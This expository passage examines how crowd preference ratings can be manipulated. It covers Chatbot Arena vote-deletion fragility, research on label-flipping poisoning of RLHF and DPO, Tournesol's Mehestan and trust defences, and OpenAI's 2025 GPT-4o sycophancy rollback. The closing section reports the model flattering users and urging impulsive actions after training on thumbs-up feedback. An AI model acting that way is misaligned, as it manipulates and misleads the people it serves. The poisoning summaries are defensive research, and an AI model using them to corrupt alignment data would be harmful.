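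When the researchers removed the second-placed model, they had to delete 38 votes to change the leader. When they removed the models in second to fifth place, they had to delete 63, still only 0.1% of the votes.

Chatbot Arena also publishes a more cautious ranking, in which models with overlapping confidence intervals can share a place. Deleting 29 votes was enough to change which models shared first place. This ranking is better because it doesn't present a near-tie as a difference, but it also has a threshold, and some model may always be close to it.

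Huang, Shen and colleagues suggest that MT-bench is more stable because it uses expert raters and carefully written questions. But MT-bench rankings based on language models' judgements were also much more stable than rankings from the open platforms, so the expert raters can't be the whole explanation. MT-bench also compares only six models, which probably leaves wider gaps between them.

A robust estimator would not fix this. In a Bradley–Terry fit, the pull of a single vote never exceeds 1, so one vote already has little influence on the score of a model with thousands of votes. Capping the pull further or taking a median might put a different model first, but the two models would still be nearly equal. Goibert and colleagues could likewise flip median rankings when opinion was almost evenly split. The mistake matters little to someone choosing between the two models, but it can mislead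 anyone who treats first place as evidence of a real difference.

Models this close are often versions of the same model, and Bradley–Terry scores understate the differences between such versions. In *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.8 million Arena votes and found that votes between versions of one model were 1.37 times as decisive as the scores predict. They attribute this to voters comparing near-copies on the few details that differ. Correcting for this barely changed the order of the leaderboard, but for a developer who wants to know whether a new version beats the old one, direct comparisons between the two are a better guide than the gap in their overall scores.

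### How the cost of manipulation grows with the data

Other researchers have shown that planted votes can change the top of Chatbot Arena's ranking. How many bad labels this takes depends on how far the result has to move. In the toy example, the runner-up needs 69 deletions to overtake a leader with a 73% win rate. With 500,000 comparisons per model and the same win rates, it would need about 6,850, which is a hundred times as many but still 1.4% of the runner-up's comparisons.

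The theory for preference training gives the same scaling. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, study flipped labels in direct preference optimisation with fixed features. They prove that reaching a chosen target model exactly takes at least

‖g‖ / (2β)

flips. Here g is the gradient of the loss on the honest data, evaluated at the target model, and β is a training setting. The loss is a sum over comparisons, so doubling the dataset with similar comparisons roughly doubles both g and the minimum number of flips. The minimum share stays about the same. For added comparisons, Yang and colleagues cite a result by Nika and colleagues (2025) that the number required also grows in proportion to the dataset.

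*Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (Kusaka, Saito and colleagues, 2025) shows that an attacker may need to flip considerably fewer labels when the reward model has few features relative to the number of comparisons. Such a model reduces all the labels to a few numbers, so many different sets of labels produce the same rewards, and the attacker can choose the set that differs least from the honest labels.

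A bigger dataset therefore protects a developer only if bad labels are harder to add than honest ones. That is usually true when the developer pays raters and checks their identities, but it may not be true on a site where accounts are free.

### Few scores per voter, each on a private scale

Tournesol's users compare two videos at a time and report, on a scale from −10 to 10, which one they would recommend more widely. By September 2024, over 10,000 active users had made over 190,000 comparisons of more than 35,000 videos. On average, each user made about 19 comparisons, and each video appeared in only about 11.

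*Robust Sparse Voting*, by Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2024), addresses two problems that arise when each voter scores only a few items. First, people use different scales, and a generous voter may happen to rate poor videos while a strict one rates good videos. Second, some items may have no honest voters, in which case one hostile voter decides the median.

To handle the second problem, they replace the usual requirement of an honest majority with Lipschitz resilience. A method is L-Lipschitz resilient if, for every voter, every item and every possible set of ballots,

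|item's score with the voter − item's score without the voter| ≤ L.

F hostile voters can then move any score by at most F × L, however extreme their reports. Neither the mean nor the median has this property for any L.

Their method, Mehestan, works in four steps:

1. Rescale each voter's scores so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1.
2. Find pairs of items that two voters both scored, each giving the two items different scores. The ratio between the voters' gaps on these pairs shows how much to stretch one voter's scores to match the other's. Combine the ratios from all comparable voters.
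3. Compare the voters' levels on the items they share, and combine the differences into an amount to add to each voter's scores.
4. For each item, combine the rescaled scores with a regularised median.

Their example has four items with true values of −2, −1, 1 and 2. Half of the voters score the first three items as −3, −2 and 0, and the other half score the last three as 0, 4 and 6. After step 1, the first group's scores are 0, 1/3 and 1, and the second group's are 0, 2/3 and 1. Both groups now have a gap of 2/3 between the two middle items, which they both scored, so no stretching is needed. But the first group's scores for these items are 1/3 higher. With enough voters, step 3 lowers the first group's scores by 1/6 and raises the second's by 1/6, so the four items get −1/6, 1/6, 5/6 and 7/6. The gaps between neighbouring items are in the ratio 1:2:1, which matches the true values. Taking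 medians straight after step 1 would give 1:4:1.

Hostile voters could use steps 2 and 3 to distort other people's scales, so Mehestan limits each voter's influence there too. It clips any suggestion that is too far from the regularised median of the voters' suggestions, then takes the average. The permitted distance grows with the number of voters, so with enough honest voters the result is an ordinary average.

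### Accuracy against resistance

The regularised median is the number z that minimises

z²/(2L) + Σ |z − xᵢ|,

where the xᵢ are the voters' scores. The first term pulls z towards zero, and the second is what an ordinary median minimises. Unless z coincides with someone's score, it equals L times the number of voters above it minus the number below. So each voter can move it by at most L.

In the table, every honest voter gives an item a score of 2, and three hostile voters then give it −100. Each cell shows the result before and after the hostile votes.

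| Honest voters | Ordinary median | L = 1 | L = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 → −100 | 1 → −2 | 0.1 → −0.2 |
| 5 | 2 → 2 | 2 → 2 | 0.5 → 0.2 |
| 20 | 2 → 2 | 2 → 2 | 2 → 1.7 |
| 50 | 2 → 2 | 2 → 2 | 2 → 2 |

A small L protects items that few people have rated, but it makes scores less accurate. With L = 0.1, an item with five honest voters gets 0.5 whether they all report 2 or all report 20, so its score depends only on how many people liked it.

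Allouah and colleagues prove that Mehestan is L-Lipschitz resilient. They also prove that it recovers the true scores, up to a common scale, if three conditions hold: all voters have the same underlying preferences, every two voters can be compared as in step 2, and every item has more than

(8/L) × (largest difference between true scores / smallest nonzero difference)²

voters. In the example with four items, the largest difference is 4 and the smallest is 1, so L = 0.1 requires 1,280 voters per item. Halving L doubles the requirement. Tournesol is nowhere near this, and its users don't all agree or share videos with one another. The researchers conjecture that no Lipschitz-resilient method can guarantee to recover the preferences of a mere majority.

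They tested Mehestan on simulated ballots from 150 voters for 300 items and measured how well the results correlated with the true scores. With reasonably full ballots and no hostile voters, it recovered the true scores, and setting L = 0.1 made it only slightly less accurate than having no limit. On the sparsest ballots, it did worse than a median taken straight after step 1 because too few voters had items in common. With hostile voters, L = 0.1 was more accurate than no limit, which did poorly because those voters could manipulate the rescaling steps.

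In the hostile test, each honest voter scored about 8% of the items and each hostile voter scored all of them. If 12 of the 150 voters (8%) are hostile, a typical item has 12 hostile scores and about 11 honest ones. Because the number of honest scores varies from item to item, the hostile voters can outnumber the honest ones on a little over half of the items. An item-by-item median does not protect those items.

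### What Tournesol runs today

Tournesol has used an adapted version of Mehestan since September 2023, as part of a system that Hoang, Beylerian and colleagues (2022, revised 2024) describe in *Solidago*. Tournesol's *Pipeline* page, which documents the software's default settings, still listed Mehestan with L = 0.1 in June 2026.

Solidago first turns each user's comparisons into scores with a generalised Bradley–Terry model. It skips Mehestan's first step, because the comparisons already have a common range. It then sets a common scale using up to 100 of the most active users with sufficient trust and fits everyone else to it, rather than comparing every user with every other. Most users rate too little for the original method, which would also be too slow for Tournesol's small server.

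This shortcut weakens the guarantee. Allouah and colleagues warn that methods relying on a reference subset usually fail to be Lipschitz resilient, because the results can jump when the subset changes. The theorem in the Solidago paper covers the final step, where it limits the effect of a user's voting rights if the rescaled scores stay fixed. But a user who enters or leaves the group of 100 could also affect other people's scores.

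Tournesol uses a regularised 20% quantile instead of a median, which is the value that about a fifth of the voting power lies below. It does this to favour videos that nearly everyone rates well over those that half the users love and half dislike. But this also makes it easier for attackers to lower a score than to raise it. With many voters, a hostile group needs only slightly more than 20% of the voting power to lower a score as far as it likes, but more than 80% to raise one as far as it likes.

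### One person with many accounts

Every guarantee stated in terms of raters assumes that the operator can count them. For example, Qiao and Valiant's lower bound on the error rises with the share of hostile raters, and a person who can open accounts freely can raise that share to any level. A statistical method that uses only votes can't distinguish twenty people who agree from one person with twenty accounts.

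Solidago therefore uses information from outside the votes. A user who confirms an email address from a hard-to-join domain, such as the World Health Organization's, receives trust directly. Trusted users can vouch for others, and trust passes along these links, shrinking by at least 20% at each step. Hoang and colleagues prove that one user's vouches can add, in total, at most four times that user's own trust, no matter how many accounts they vouch for.

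Accounts without trust can still vote, but they share a limited allowance. For each video, the total voting power given to users beyond their trust can't exceed

2 + 0.1 × (total trust of the users who rated the video).

If the trusted raters of a video have a total trust of 10, any number of fake accounts together get at most 3 votes. With L = 0.1, these votes can move the final score by at most 0.3, or about 29 points starting from zero on the −100 to 100 scale that users see. The defence also limits honest newcomers, who must share the 3 votes with any fake accounts that rate the video.

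In simulations, a smaller L helped when many users were untrustworthy, and a larger L was more accurate when most were trustworthy. The simulations assumed that every user with a trusted email address was honest, but real institutions have dishonest members, and attackers can take over accounts.

### Real people who vote together

Proof of identity doesn't stop a group of real people from coordinating. If thirty of 10,000 users do so, only 0.3% of raters deviate. But if all thirty rate a video that only ten others have rated, they are three quarters of its voters. The same kind of concentration made SHIFT's median fail when 26 of 50 raters deviated on the same entries, and it is easier to achieve here because voters choose what to rate.

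A per-person limit does little against such a group. Thirty fully trusted users with L = 0.1 can together move a score by up to 3, enough to take a displayed score from 0 to −95. Lowering L to 0.01 would limit the drop to about 29 points, but a video with honest supporters would then need about 100 of them to reach the score it can now reach with ten.

Coordination can also be honest. Thirty doctors who organise to mark down a misleading health video would produce the same pattern of votes as a dishonest group. Assigning items to raters at random would stop groups from choosing their targets, but Tournesol would then lose the judgements people volunteer about videos they have watched.

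### When most users lean the same way

A more ordinary problem can arise without fake accounts or coordination. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

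The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI explained that user feedback can favour agreeable answers, and that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". The thumbs data may not be the whole cause, because the update also changed how the model used memory and more recent data, and OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment.

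Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests hostile users. If most users rate a flattering answer slightly too highly (for example, 80% give it one point too many and the other 20% rate it correctly), the error is in the centre of the data, where robust methods place their estimate.

| Method | Error |
|---|---|
| Mean | 0.8 |
| Trimmed mean, 10% off each end | 0.875 |
| Median | 1 |

The median does worst because it ignores the users who got it right. Mehestan wouldn't help either. It corrects for voters who rate everything generously, but not for those who favor one kind of answer, and its limit on each person's influence does little when millions of people err in the same direction. Methods that drop or invert labels that disagree with the majority would remove or reverse the accurate ratings.

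More ratings of the same kind can't reveal this problem, just as they can't reveal a bias that AI judges share. Detecting it takes a different source of evidence. OpenAI had such evidence before the launch, because some of its expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. But the company released the model because offline evaluations looked good and users in a small trial liked it. Its release process didn't include an evaluation for sycophancy. OpenAI has since committed to adding one and to blocking launches over qualitative concerns even when user tests look good.
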